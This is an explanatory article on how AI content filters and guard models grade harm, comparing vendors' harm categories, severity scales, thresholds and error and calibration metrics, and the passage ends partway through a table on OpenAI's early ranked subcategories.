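# How harm severity scales for AI content filters are built, and why they disagree

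## What a content filter measures and decides

An AI content filter is software that classifies text or images by the harm they may contain, and flags or blocks whatever exceeds a set limit. Companies use filters to check what goes into and comes out of chatbots, and to check posts and comments on websites. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon each run one as an online service. A service that returns harm categories and scores for whatever a customer sends it is usually called a moderation API. Other filters are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is harmful, often with weights that anyone can download. Nearly all of these products divide harm into named categories, such as hate or self-harm, and many attach a level or a score to each. These levels and scores mostly aren't interchangeable between products, because some express how likely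 the content is to be harmful and others express how severe the harm would be.

### From message to action

The content filter in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, grades text in four harm categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and assigns a severity level in each. A severity level is a step on an ordered scale of how bad the content would be if it is harmful. Microsoft's levels are safe, low, medium and high. Its definitions, as of June 2026, give "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. If the classifier follows these definitions, it rates the message low for hate and presumably safe in the other three categories.

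The filter then applies a threshold, the level or score at which it starts to flag or block. The customer sets one for each harm category. The insult goes through if the hate threshold is medium, but the filter flags it if the threshold is low, even though the classifier's output is the same. So when two companies use the same product and treat the same message differently, the first thing to check is their settings.

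After a filter scores content, the service or its customer decides what to do with it, so the same score can lead one site to delete a comment and another to warn the commenter. Microsoft offered two actions in June 2026: annotate, which records the result and lets the content through, or annotate and block. Other services leave this step to the customer. OpenAI, in its moderation guide as of November 2026, suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or intervening with the account behind it, and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service from Amazon's cloud division that only returns scores, leaving the customer to write the rule for blocking, passing, retrying or logging. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity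 Online*, as of February 2025, listed feedback to the commenter as one use of its scores, along with helping moderators and letting readers hide toxic comments.

### Where the filter sits

A filter on the prompt can stop a request before the model answers it. A filter on the response can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, and it has more information to use. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the two as separate tasks. For prompts, the guard model receives only the user's text, and for responses it receives both the text and the answer. AI agents, which call other programs to complete tasks, add more places to check. Microsoft's guardrails can also scan what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back, though both options were still in preview in June 2026.

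Filters also differ in when they return scores. OpenAI has an option to moderate a response as the model generates it. The model writes its answer as usual, and the scores come with it. If the application streams the answer to the user, the scores arrive only after the whole answer is finished, so a developer who wants to screen it has to hold it back until then.

Filters on users' posts check text that a person wrote, often with no chatbot involved. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its content safety service, as of November 2024, lists social networks, game chats, product reviews and news comments among the intended uses. Over-blocking, which means blocking content that the stated policy allows, takes away a person's own words in these settings, whereas in a chatbot it usually takes away an answer.

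A content filter is a classifier separate from the model, so a block by the filter is different from a refusal by the model. A chatbot that declines to write a threat does so because of its training, and its refusal comes with no harm category, score or threshold for a customer to adjust. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour; when a filter blocks a response, it empties the content field and gives the model no feedback.

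A filter's block and a model's own refusal can look identical to the user, and the logs aren't much clearer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, as of November 2026, separates three cases. A classifier that interrupts an answer produces a response with the stop reason "refusal", an input that fails validation produces an error code, and a refusal by the model itself is ordinary text. Anthropic warns that the interrupted answer technically counts as a successful response, so a customer who monitors only error rates will miss it. Google's *Safety settings*, as of October 2026, says that a blocked prompt or response in the Gemini API does produce an error. It also lists the adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so much of what users attribute to "the filter" may be the model declining or a built-in protection that customers cannot change.

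The two mechanisms also interfere with each other. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing to provide. An auditor who counts every flagged response as a missed harm (content that the policy forbids and the filter lets through) would wrongly count such refusals as failures.

### What kind, how likely, how bad

A filter's output can carry three pieces of information: what kind of harm the content belongs to, how likely it is to belong there, and how severe it would be. Guard models show how easily the third drops out. Most of them, as Liu and colleagues describe, first decide between safe and unsafe, and name a category only if the verdict is unsafe. The probability score comes from the raw values z that the model assigns to the two possible answer words:

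p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

This formula doesn't include severity. A mild insult and a detailed death threat can both score 0.99, because the model's confidence that each is unsafe may be equally high. A developer who wants a severity level has to train the model to predict one. *BingoGuard* (Yin et al., 2025) trains a guard model to predict both a safe/unsafe label and a severity level, using a severity rubric for each of 11 harmful topics. A rubric is the set of written definitions and examples that a labeller uses to decide which level content belongs to.

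Google illustrates the difference between probability and severity with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." Google writes that the first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. Google gives no scores, so suppose the first sentence has a probability score of 0.7 and a severity level of 2, and the second has a probability score of 0.4 and a severity level of 4. A filter that blocks at a probability of 0.6 would block only the first sentence. A filter that blocks at severity level 4 would block only the second, and both filters would be working as designed. As of October 2026, the Gemini API blocked on probability alone, whereas Google Cloud's version for business customers also offered a severity score.

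In everyday language, the probability that a message is harmful often does not match how severe the harm would be. "I could kill my brother" is probably a figure of speech, so its probability of being a threat is low, but the harm is grave if the speaker means it. "You are so stupid" is certainly an insult, but a minor one. A filter that applies a threshold to probability treats the insult as more urgent than the possible threat.

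### Levels that have an order but no distances

Severity levels are usually ordinal: they rank content by how bad it is but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. They therefore can't be meaningfully multiplied by probability, the way an insurer multiplies the chance of a fire by its cost. Microsoft's Transparency Note, for example, numbers its levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but nothing in the definitions makes it twice as bad.

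Averages have the same problem. Suppose chatbot A gives one reply at level 0 and one at level 6, while chatbot B gives two replies at level 4. A averages 3 and B averages 4, so B looks worse. If the same four levels are renumbered 0, 1, 3 and 10, which keeps their order, A averages 5 and B averages 3, so A looks worse even though the replies haven't changed. Anyone who reports an average severity is making an assumption about the size of the steps between levels and should state it. The share of replies at or above a given level doesn't depend on such an assumption.

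Setting a threshold requires only that the severity tiers be in order. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts content into five tiers from benign to extreme and defines three policies. The strict policy allows only the benign tier, the moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows everything up to the moderate tier. But the paper's guard model outputs a score from 0 to 100, with a band of 20 points for each tier, which treats the step from benign to low as equal to the step from high to extreme. This probably matters little for placing a threshold at 20, 40 or 60. It matters more in training, where the model's reward falls in proportion to the distance between its score and the target.

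### Counting errors

Counting a filter's errors requires a policy that defines which messages are forbidden. If a filter allows a reply from the moderate tier of Ding and colleagues, it has missed a harm under their moderate policy, but the same reply is acceptable under their loose one. Once the policy is fixed, four counts are enough to measure the filter's errors. The counts below are invented for a set of 1,000 messages, 100 of which the policy forbids.

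| | Policy forbids | Policy allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Filter passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of allowed messages that the filter flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Recall is the share of forbidden messages that it flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are missed harms. Precision is the share of flagged messages that the policy forbids, 80 of 125, or 64%.

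Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% here, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 90%. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are mostly harmless items flagged or harmful items missed. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Google's Gemma-2-9B judged 83% correctly and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 85%, but their errors differed. Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. A children's site would probably prefer Gemma, while a forum for crime novelists would probably prefer gpt-4.1-mini.

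Precision depends on what share of the messages is harmful. If the filter in the table had the same recall and false positive rate but screened 10,000 messages, of which the policy forbids 100, it would still catch 80 of them but would also flag 495 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 64% to 14%. A vendor's precision figure from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where one message in a hundred is harmful.

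Calibration concerns the scores behind the verdicts. It is the match between a score and the real frequency of harm among content with that score: of all messages that score 0.9, about 90% should turn out to be harmful. Suppose the filter in the table gave each of its 125 flagged messages a 0.9. Good calibration would put about 112 forbidden messages among them. There are 80, so the filter is overconfident by 26 percentage points. Researchers usually report one summary figure, the expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

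ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

If the same filter was 98% confident about each of the 875 messages it passed and was right about 97.7% of them, its calibration error across all messages is only 3.5 points. The large bin of easy, harmless messages outweighs the 26-point gap among flagged messages. Hu found a similar split in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had a calibration error of 3 points on harmful items and 73 points on harmless ones.

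Guard models often do badly even on the summary figure. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on public datasets, and the best average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a lower error of 4.3% for one guard. Models that classify well aren't necessarily well calibrated. In the tests in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were two of the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than a competitor's. Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve classification, either. Hu cut the calibration error of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by rescaling each model's scores with a single fitted number, which didn't change any verdicts.

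All of this applies to probability scores. A severity score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of content with that score is harmful, and AWS's *Score definitions*, as of June 2026, separates its severity score from the model's certainty. Ding and colleagues call their severity score "calibrated", but they mainly mean that the training scores were rescaled to fit each dataset's safe/unsafe labels.

### Agreement between two judges

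Two filters with the same accuracy can disagree about which messages to block. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had language models classify hateful content while playing characters with different political leanings. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the characters differed in how readily they labelled content as harmful.

Counting how often two judges agree overstates their agreement when most content is harmless, since two filters that each pass a random 90% of messages would agree on 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

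κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the judges agree on everything, 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance. As a check, Hu had two language models relabel 150 of the test items, and their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87. This basic form of kappa ignores the order of severity levels, so a disagreement between levels 0 and 6 counts the same as one between 4 and 6. Weighted versions penalise the larger gap more, but whoever picks the weights has to decide how far apart the levels are.

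## Comparing the harm categories vendors use

Most vendors divide harm too differently for their filters to be compared category by category. The same insult can count as an insult in Amazon's filter, hate in Microsoft's, harassment in OpenAI's, and acceptable speech under the standard behind Meta's guard models. Anyone who switches filters or combines results from several has to translate between their categories and will lose information.

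### The lists

Microsoft last updated the list of harm categories for Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation API, in November 2025. Among the other large vendors, OpenAI lists its categories in *Moderation*, AWS in *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, and Google and Google Cloud on their safety pages. Llama Guard, Meta's family of open guard models, uses the names of the 13 hazards in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks.

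The French company Mistral AI launched its moderation API with nine categories, listed in Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024). The company retired the original model in March 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* lists the successor's updated categories as Dangerous, Criminal and Jailbreaking.

| Filter | As of | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | November 2025 | hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm |
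| OpenAI moderation API | August 2026 | harassment, harassment/threatening, hate, hate/threatening, illicit, illicit/violent, self-harm, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions, sexual, sexual/minors, violence, violence/graphic |
| Gemini API | October 2026 | harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak |
| Google Cloud | July 2026 | harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content |
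| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | July 2026 | hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 2025 | violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections |
| Mistral, first model | November 2024 | sexual, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, health, financial, law, personally identifiable information |
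| Mistral, current model | 2026 | updated with dangerous, criminal and jailbreaking |

If Mistral split its old "dangerous and criminal" category in two, added jailbreaking and kept the rest, its current list has eleven entries.

The number of categories is a poor guide to how much a filter covers. OpenAI's thirteen categories fall under six broader ones: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Microsoft has only four, but one is self-harm, which neither Google nor Amazon lists separately, though Google's "dangerous" category may catch some of it. A few entries aren't kinds of harmful content. Jailbreak and prompt attack cover attempts to get round the safeguards, and Microsoft's page also lists task adherence, which covers AI agents whose actions stray from the user's instructions.

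A filter may block a harm that is missing from the vendor's list of categories. Google always blocks content that endangers children, and Google Cloud also blocks sensitive personal data in responses; customers can't adjust either filter. Filters may also fail to check for a harm that is on the list. Seven of OpenAI's categories, including hate and sexual/minors, don't work on images. If a customer sends only an image, the API returns a score of 0 for those categories, which an auditor could easily mistake for a clean result.

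Anthropic has no row because it doesn't appear to offer customers a comparable list of graded categories for the classifiers that interrupt Claude's answers. Neither of the mapping studies below covers an Anthropic filter.

### Translating one list into another

Two papers by a team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and a local university include full tables matching vendors' harm categories to the team's own six: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. The team needed these matches to score the vendors' filters. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a test set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, each with Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations, and reports how 13 filters performed on it. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter the team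 built for the Singapore government and compares it with commercial ones.

Insults and physical violence have a single level in this scheme, and the other four categories have two. For hate, level 1 is a derogatory statement about a protected group and level 2 is an explicit call for harm. For misconduct, level 1 is socially unacceptable behaviour and level 2 is illegal. LionGuard 2 treats the levels as nested, so anything at level 2 also counts as level 1. It outputs two probabilities for a category with levels:

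p₁ = P(level 1 or higher), p₂ = P(level 2), with 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

A call to burn down a temple might get 0.95 and 0.90, for example, and a stereotype about the same religion 0.90 and 0.10.

The team matched categories by comparing their definitions, and a developer can use the result to translate between two vendors' categories. To translate an OpenAI category, the developer finds its match in the Singapore scheme, then looks for the Microsoft category with the same match. In the table below, the middle column is the team's own mapping, and the right-hand column comes from reversing its Microsoft mapping.

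| OpenAI | Singapore scheme | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | insults | hate |
| harassment/threatening | violence | violence |
| hate | hate, levels 1 and 2 | hate |
| hate/threatening | hate level 2, and violence | hate and violence |
| illicit | misconduct level 2 | violence |
| illicit/violent | violence, and misconduct level 2 | violence |
| self-harm | self-harm, levels 1 and 2 | self-harm |
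| self-harm/intent | self-harm level 1 | self-harm |
| self-harm/instructions | self-harm level 2 | self-harm |
| sexual, sexual/minors | sexual, levels 1 and 2 | sexual |
| violence, violence/graphic | violence | violence |

Most rows in the table look sensible but can fail when applied to a real message. OpenAI's example for its illicit category is "how to shoplift". The table puts this phrase in Microsoft's violence category, because the team matched that category to "violence or misconduct (level 2)". But Microsoft defines violence as language about weapons or about physical actions meant to hurt, damage or kill, which doesn't cover shoplifting. Each step of the translation is defensible, but together they put the phrase in the wrong category.

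The self-harm rows have a similar problem. The team gives "I've taken a bunch of pills" as an example of level 2. Under OpenAI's definitions, this message belongs in self-harm/intent, which covers people who say they are harming themselves, but the table assigns that category to level 1. A mapping table is therefore not enough, and a developer should also run a sample of real messages through both filters and count which labels occur together.

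The two papers give identical mappings for the six outside filters they share. The same people wrote both, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision is unavoidable. They mainly report whether a filter flagged a text under any mapped category, which depends less on each row of the mapping being correct.

### Where translation breaks down

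One vendor's category often covers several of another's. Microsoft's hate category corresponds to both hate and insults in the Singapore scheme, and Amazon separates the two as well. Suppose a gaming site uses Amazon's filter to block hate but lets players insult each other. If it moves to Microsoft's filter, it has to use one threshold for both. The site could raise the threshold to let mild insults through, but some prejudice would probably get through too, since Microsoft's examples put "I hate you" and a hostile stereotype about an identity group in the same low band. If a site moves from Microsoft to Amazon, somebody has to reread the flagged messages to find which were only insults, because the old logs label both as "hate". It's safer to store the narrowest labels a filter offers, because merging them later is easy.

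Some content also belongs in two categories at once, such as a threat against a religious group. Vidgen and colleagues tried to keep their hazards mutually exclusive with tie-break rules, so a violent crime of a sexual nature counts only as a sex-related crime. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of the MLCommons standard, which drops this requirement for people labelling responses. They only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category. Category totals from a system with tie-break rules aren't comparable with totals from one that allows several labels.

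Other categories have no counterpart. The Singapore team found no match for Llama Guard's specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections categories, and excluded all four from the scoring. Tan and colleagues did the same with medical, financial and legal advice in SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests. Excluding these categories is fair to filters that don't claim to cover them, but it hides a large difference between products. For WildGuard, an open guard model, Chua and colleagues could map only a single verdict on whether the text was harmful.

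Differences between vendors are hardest to notice when categories share a name but cover different content. For hate, vendors protect different groups. OpenAI and Amazon both name sexual orientation. The Singapore scheme follows the country's constitution and employment guidelines, which don't name it, so a slur about someone's sexuality counts as an insult rather than hate. Singapore's scheme does protect age, which OpenAI's definition doesn't list.

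Definitions of violence vary even more. OpenAI's category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, and its documentation shows a frame from a war film scoring 0.86. Amazon's covers threats and the glorification of violence. The MLCommons standard allows descriptions of violent crime and forbids only responses that enable, encourage or endorse it. A factual news report about a murder fits OpenAI's definition but neither of the others.

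These differences can distort a benchmark. The Singapore scheme's examples of level 1 sexual content include a conversation about how condoms work. OpenAI explicitly excludes sex education from its sexual category, yet the team mapped that category to both levels. If OpenAI's filter passes the condom conversation, the benchmark may count this as an error even though it is correct under OpenAI's definition.

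### Insults, drugs and medical advice

The next table applies the published definitions to three pieces of content. The entries are interpretations of the definitions rather than test results, and the last column uses the 2025 version of the MLCommons standard.

| Content | Microsoft | OpenAI | Gemini API | Amazon | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chess players are idiots" | hate, judging by its examples | harassment | harassment | insults | allowed |
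| Instructions for making an illegal drug | no clear match | illicit | dangerous | probably misconduct | non-violent crimes |
| Medical advice without a disclaimer | no match | no match | no match | no match | specialized advice |

OpenAI classifies hateful content about groups without protected status, such as chess players, as harassment. MLCommons lets a chatbot demean people for their profession, politics or criminal history, so a company that wants to stop its chatbot from mocking police officers or party members needs its own rule. Google Cloud describes harassment as comments "targeting another individual", which might not cover an insult to a whole group, whereas the definition in Google's Gemini API isn't limited to individuals.

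How a filter classifies drug content depends largely on whose law applies. The Singapore scheme's Level 2 misconduct covers anything illegal under Singapore law, so it would include advice on buying cannabis. MLCommons forbids help with "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances", which leaves open what to do about a drug that is legal in one country and banned in another. Classification also depends on whether the filter judges the question or the answer. OpenAI's shoplifting example suggests that a question alone can be flagged, while the MLCommons standard evaluates only the chatbot's response. A question about combining two prescription medicines involves no crime and belongs with medical advice.

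MLCommons accepts medical, legal, financial and electoral advice only if the response includes a disclaimer. Labellers don't check whether the advice is correct, so a response that gives the wrong dose passes under this category if it has a disclaimer. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it's weak protection for patients.

Mistral's health, financial and law categories may work differently from specialized advice, although they look similar. Mistral AI's *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service* shows a text that the company calls safe but that scores high on "financial", which suggests that the category marks a topic rather than a harm. A customer who blocks on every Mistral category could therefore block ordinary conversations about money.

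### What one category did to therapy transcripts

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much a single category can matter in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*. They took 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality counselling transcripts from an existing dataset. They ran each transcript five times through OpenAI's moderation API, Google's open guard model ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, and kept the majority verdict.

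Llama Guard 3 flagged about 28%, OpenAI's filter 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under Specialized Advice, a category that OpenAI doesn't have. Without those flags, its rate would have been roughly 3%, close to the other two. A clinic that saw only the overall rates might wrongly conclude that Llama Guard is fourteen times as strict as OpenAI's filter.

Counsellors routinely offer guidance, so a filter that treats specialized advice as unsafe will flag a lot of ordinary counselling. The extra flags didn't help Llama Guard much in finding harmful responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and acceptable responses, was 0.51, and guessing would give 0.50. The other two filters did about as badly. But the annotators labelled the transcripts with OpenAI's categories, so an advice flag that was correct under Meta's list could still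 count as a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also tried giving the filters each other's category definitions to make the verdicts more comparable, but the results weren't reliable. OpenAI's moderation API, for example, still used its own fixed labels.

### One shared list or a policy for each product

Most of this translation would be unnecessary if every vendor used the same list. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a shared standard would give companies, researchers and regulators a common language. It would also set a minimum for all models in all regions, which vendors could exceed. The standard treats sexual content and specialized advice as "contextual" hazards, which a product can leave out if they do no harm in that product. The clinic could drop specialized advice and keep the other eleven hazards.

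Vendors can use the same category name but define it differently. According to Kim and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 treats specialized advice as unsafe even when it includes a disclaimer, while the MLCommons category of the same name makes an exception for disclaimers. The MLCommons list also changed between 2024 and 2025, going from 13 hazards to 12 when elections became part of specialized advice. The Singapore team's tables still list the two separately for Llama Guard 4. A company that reports results "by MLCommons category" should therefore state which version of the list it used and whose definitions.

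The stronger objection is that products differ in what they should allow. Vidgen and colleagues point out that an assistant in a doctor's office needs very different standards from a tool for creative writers. They designed their benchmark for adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and they warned that good results wouldn't automatically carry over to therapy. Tan and colleagues advise developers to start with a taxonomy that matches how their product is used. They say each of their labels can be mapped to the major frameworks, but in their tables several Llama Guard categories have no equivalent in the Singapore scheme.

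Some newer guard models accept the operator's policy as input, so the operator can define the categories it wants instead of translating someone else's. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with downloadable weights in October 2025. Chua and colleagues gave it the RabakBench definitions directly, so they needed no mapping. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.7 out of 100, the second highest of the 13 filters.

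This is encouraging, but the comparison favoured gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the test's definitions while the other filters used their own. The top score, 82.3, went to Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba with fixed categories, so a filter can do well without reading a policy. The approach also requires the operator to write definitions precise enough for a model to apply, and the operator's figures can't be compared with another company's unless both publish their policies. An auditor needs both the exact policy text and the model version.

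A shared list probably works best for harms that almost no product allows, such as child sexual exploitation or help with chemical weapons. The right rule for insults, sexual content and professional advice depends much more on the product and its users. Operators should write their own definitions for these and publish them with their results.

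## Reading the severity levels vendors publish

Microsoft publishes unusually detailed definitions of its severity levels, eight for each of its four main harm categories. The levels put content in a roughly sensible order, but they combine several kinds of badness in one number. "Medium" violence, for example, covers both an autopsy report and advice on killing a stranger. OpenAI, Alibaba and Hive, which sells moderation software, rank content in other ways, so the same message can be near the top of one scale and in the middle of another.

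### Azure's eight levels for hate and self-harm

Azure AI Content Safety grades text from 0 to 7. The table below paraphrases the definitions in Microsoft's *Harm categories*, as of November 2025. An identity group is a set of people who share an attribute such as race, gender or disability.

| Level | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyday uses of "hate"; neutral mentions of identity groups | figures of speech, such as killing yourself over a project |
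| 1 | statistics, news and teaching material about hate | statistics, news, medical and first-aid information |
| 2 | favourable or protective speech about identity groups; slurs quoted in research; insults that don't target an identity group | fiction that depicts suicide without endorsing it |
| 3 | stereotypes and prejudiced opinions; discriminatory job adverts | personal experiences, including requests for help; prejudiced opinions about self-harm |
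| 4 | insults, slurs and mockery aimed at identity groups | mockery of victims; wishes to harm oneself |
| 5 | claims that a group is inferior; Holocaust denial | urging someone to kill themselves; instructions for self-harm other than suicide |
| 6 | threats and calls for violence against a group | instructions for suicide |
| 7 | planning or praising hate crimes; recruitment for supremacist groups | glorifying suicide |

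From level 3 up, the hate column goes from prejudice to insults, dehumanisation, calls for violence and finally hate crimes. The order of the self-harm column is more debatable, because it ranks praise for suicide above instructions for it, although a working method could easily do more harm.

At least one entry looks like a mistake. Microsoft's list for hate level 0 includes pejorative language expressing dislike of identity groups, which seems to belong at level 3 or 4. The definitions describe what Microsoft intends, and the classifier may not always match them. A customer who depends on a particular boundary should send test messages to the API and check the levels it returns.

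### From eight levels to four

Most customers probably never see the eight levels. According to Microsoft's *Text Operations*, the reference page for the September 2024 version of the API, the service returns four levels unless the customer asks for eight. It merges each pair of neighbouring levels by rounding down to the even number:

returned level = 2 × ⌊full level / 2⌋

On the four-level scale, levels 0 and 1 become 0 (safe), 2 and 3 become 2 (low), 4 and 5 become 4 (medium), and 6 and 7 become 6 (high). For images, the classifier returns only these four levels.

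The merged four-level scale can't support some reasonable policies. A forum might want to allow speech in defence of minorities (hate level 2) but block stereotypes about them (level 3), and the merged scale reports both as 2. Some products do use the full scale. WSO2, whose software can pass messages through Azure's filter, shows sample settings that block self-harm at level 3 and hate at level 4. A threshold of 3 works only if the API returns eight levels. If it returns four, level 3 content is reported as 2 and gets through, so the threshold has the same effect as a threshold of 4.

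Band names aren't consistent either. Foundry calls the bottom band "safe", while a Microsoft tool that tests customers' applications calls its lowest label "very low". "Low" and "medium" can also name filter settings rather than severity bands. In Microsoft's *Content Safety Moderation with Windows Copilot Runtime*, the medium setting lets through levels 0 to 3 and the low setting only levels 0 and 1. In Foundry, too, a low threshold is the strictest, because it flags everything of low severity or above. But Microsoft's table of Foundry thresholds, as of June 2026, labels it the "least restrictive setting", so an administrator who relied on the table to loosen the filter would choose the strictest threshold instead.

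### Do the levels reflect the consequences of showing content?

Microsoft writes that a level should indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content." This is a sensible aim for a filter, which decides what to show, but three of Microsoft's entries fit it badly.

Microsoft's definition of hate level 2 begins with positive characterisation or protection of identity groups. Neutral mentions of the same groups are level 0, so praising a group ranks as more severe than mentioning it. It's hard to see how showing the praise could do more harm. Perhaps Microsoft treats emotional language about identity as a warning sign, since the definition refers to speech that triggers "a favorable emotional response".

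Microsoft's example contradicts this. A sentence saying that police shouldn't kill or mistreat Black people because of their skin colour appears at level 1, which counts as "safe". In Foundry's four-level version, the definition of "low" also lists protection of identity groups alongside discrimination, but the police example is under "safe". Microsoft probably put protective speech under "low" deliberately, because its image scale rates pictures of a "No Hate Speech" movement as low, the same level as employment discrimination. A site that blocks from low upwards could therefore block an anti-racism campaign, and should test for this before launch.

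In Microsoft's example of self-harm level 3, someone whose friend recently died by suicide describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Level 3 counts as low severity. That label is defensible if the level describes only the effect on other people who read the message, but it doesn't measure the danger the writer may be in. A moderator who works through a queue from the highest level down would read this message after every insult aimed at an identity group, because those insults are level 4.

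The plea is also close to the boundary with level 4, which covers wishes or fantasies about self-harm. A message from someone who wants to hurt themselves is therefore rated medium if it doesn't ask for help and low if it does, though asking for help doesn't obviously mean the person is at less risk. Level 3 also includes prejudiced opinions about self-harm, and Foundry's low band includes instructions for drastic weight loss. No threshold handles all of these messages well. Blocking from low upwards blocks the plea, while blocking from medium upwards lets it through without marking it as urgent. A service with vulnerable users needs a separate rule that sends first-person messages about self-harm to someone who can respond, whatever their level.

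One of Microsoft's examples for violence is advice to travel to another city, kill a stranger and rely on the lack of any connection to avoid being caught. Microsoft rates it level 5, which converts to medium, and Foundry uses the same example for its medium band. The high band is mostly for terrorism, extremist propaganda and mass killing, but it also includes stalking and forced labour.

The advice on murder may rank lower because it is generic, whereas Microsoft's example for level 7 describes a bomb threat against a hospital by someone who already has the explosives. That would explain why the bomb threat ranks higher, but not why stalking does. It also doesn't fit the self-harm scale, where instructions for suicide are high (level 6) even though a method for killing someone else is only medium on the violence scale. A customer who sets the violence threshold to high, perhaps to allow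 war reporting, also lets through advice on murder.

### What raises the level

Microsoft's definitions are easier to understand as several scales combined. The table below separates some of the factors that raise a level, with examples from the published lists.

| Factor | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | violence in a news report: 1 | violence in a novel or game: 2 |
| Topic | hunting and shooting sports: 1 | autopsies and meat plants: 4 |
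| Explicitness | suicide with little gore: 2 | suicide with moderate gore: 4 |
| Endorsement | mentioning a genocide without endorsing it: 4 | glorifying extreme violence: 7 |
| Instruction | asking for help with thoughts of self-harm: 3 | instructions for self-harm: 5; for suicide: 6 |
| Scale of harm | advice on killing one stranger: 5 | mass killings: 6 |

Each factor is reasonable to consider, but the factors can conflict, and the definitions include no rule for weighing them. A newspaper article about a genocide is level 1 for its setting and level 4 for its topic, so two careful labellers could choose different levels and both cite the published definitions.

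The lower levels of the scale resemble an age rating. Level 0 is for content suitable for all audiences, including children, and an autopsy report may be rated level 4 because many people wouldn't want a child to read it. The higher levels have more to do with crime and terrorism. Customers can use both kinds of information, but for different decisions. An archive of court records, for example, might want to allow autopsy reports and block advice on murder. It can't do this with four levels, because both are rated medium. With eight levels it can block everything rated 5 or higher, but it would then also allow texts that blame victims of abuse, which are rated level 4 like autopsy reports.

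The same band also means different things in different harm categories. In the eight-level definitions, adverts for condoms are level 4 sexual content, which is reported as medium. Holocaust denial in the hate category, advice on murder in the violence category and telling someone to kill themselves in the self-harm category are also reported as medium. Few people would consider these equally bad, so a company that sets all four thresholds to medium may be applying a less consistent standard than it believes. Reading each category's examples would be a better way to choose its threshold.

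Microsoft's Azure and Foundry definitions don't always match, either. Mentions of masturbation are level 6, or high, in Azure's definitions and medium in Foundry's. Foundry's medium band for hate covers insults to individuals, yet its example of low-severity hate is a personal insult. The Microsoft Transparency Note is consistent with that example, since it rates "you are an idiot" as level 2, or low. An auditor should therefore record the product and page each level came from.

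### OpenAI's ranked subcategories

OpenAI started with something closer to a severity scale than its current API suggests. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how the company built an early version of its filter. They divided three of their five categories into numbered ranks:

| Category | 0 (allowed) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
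|---|---|---|---|---|
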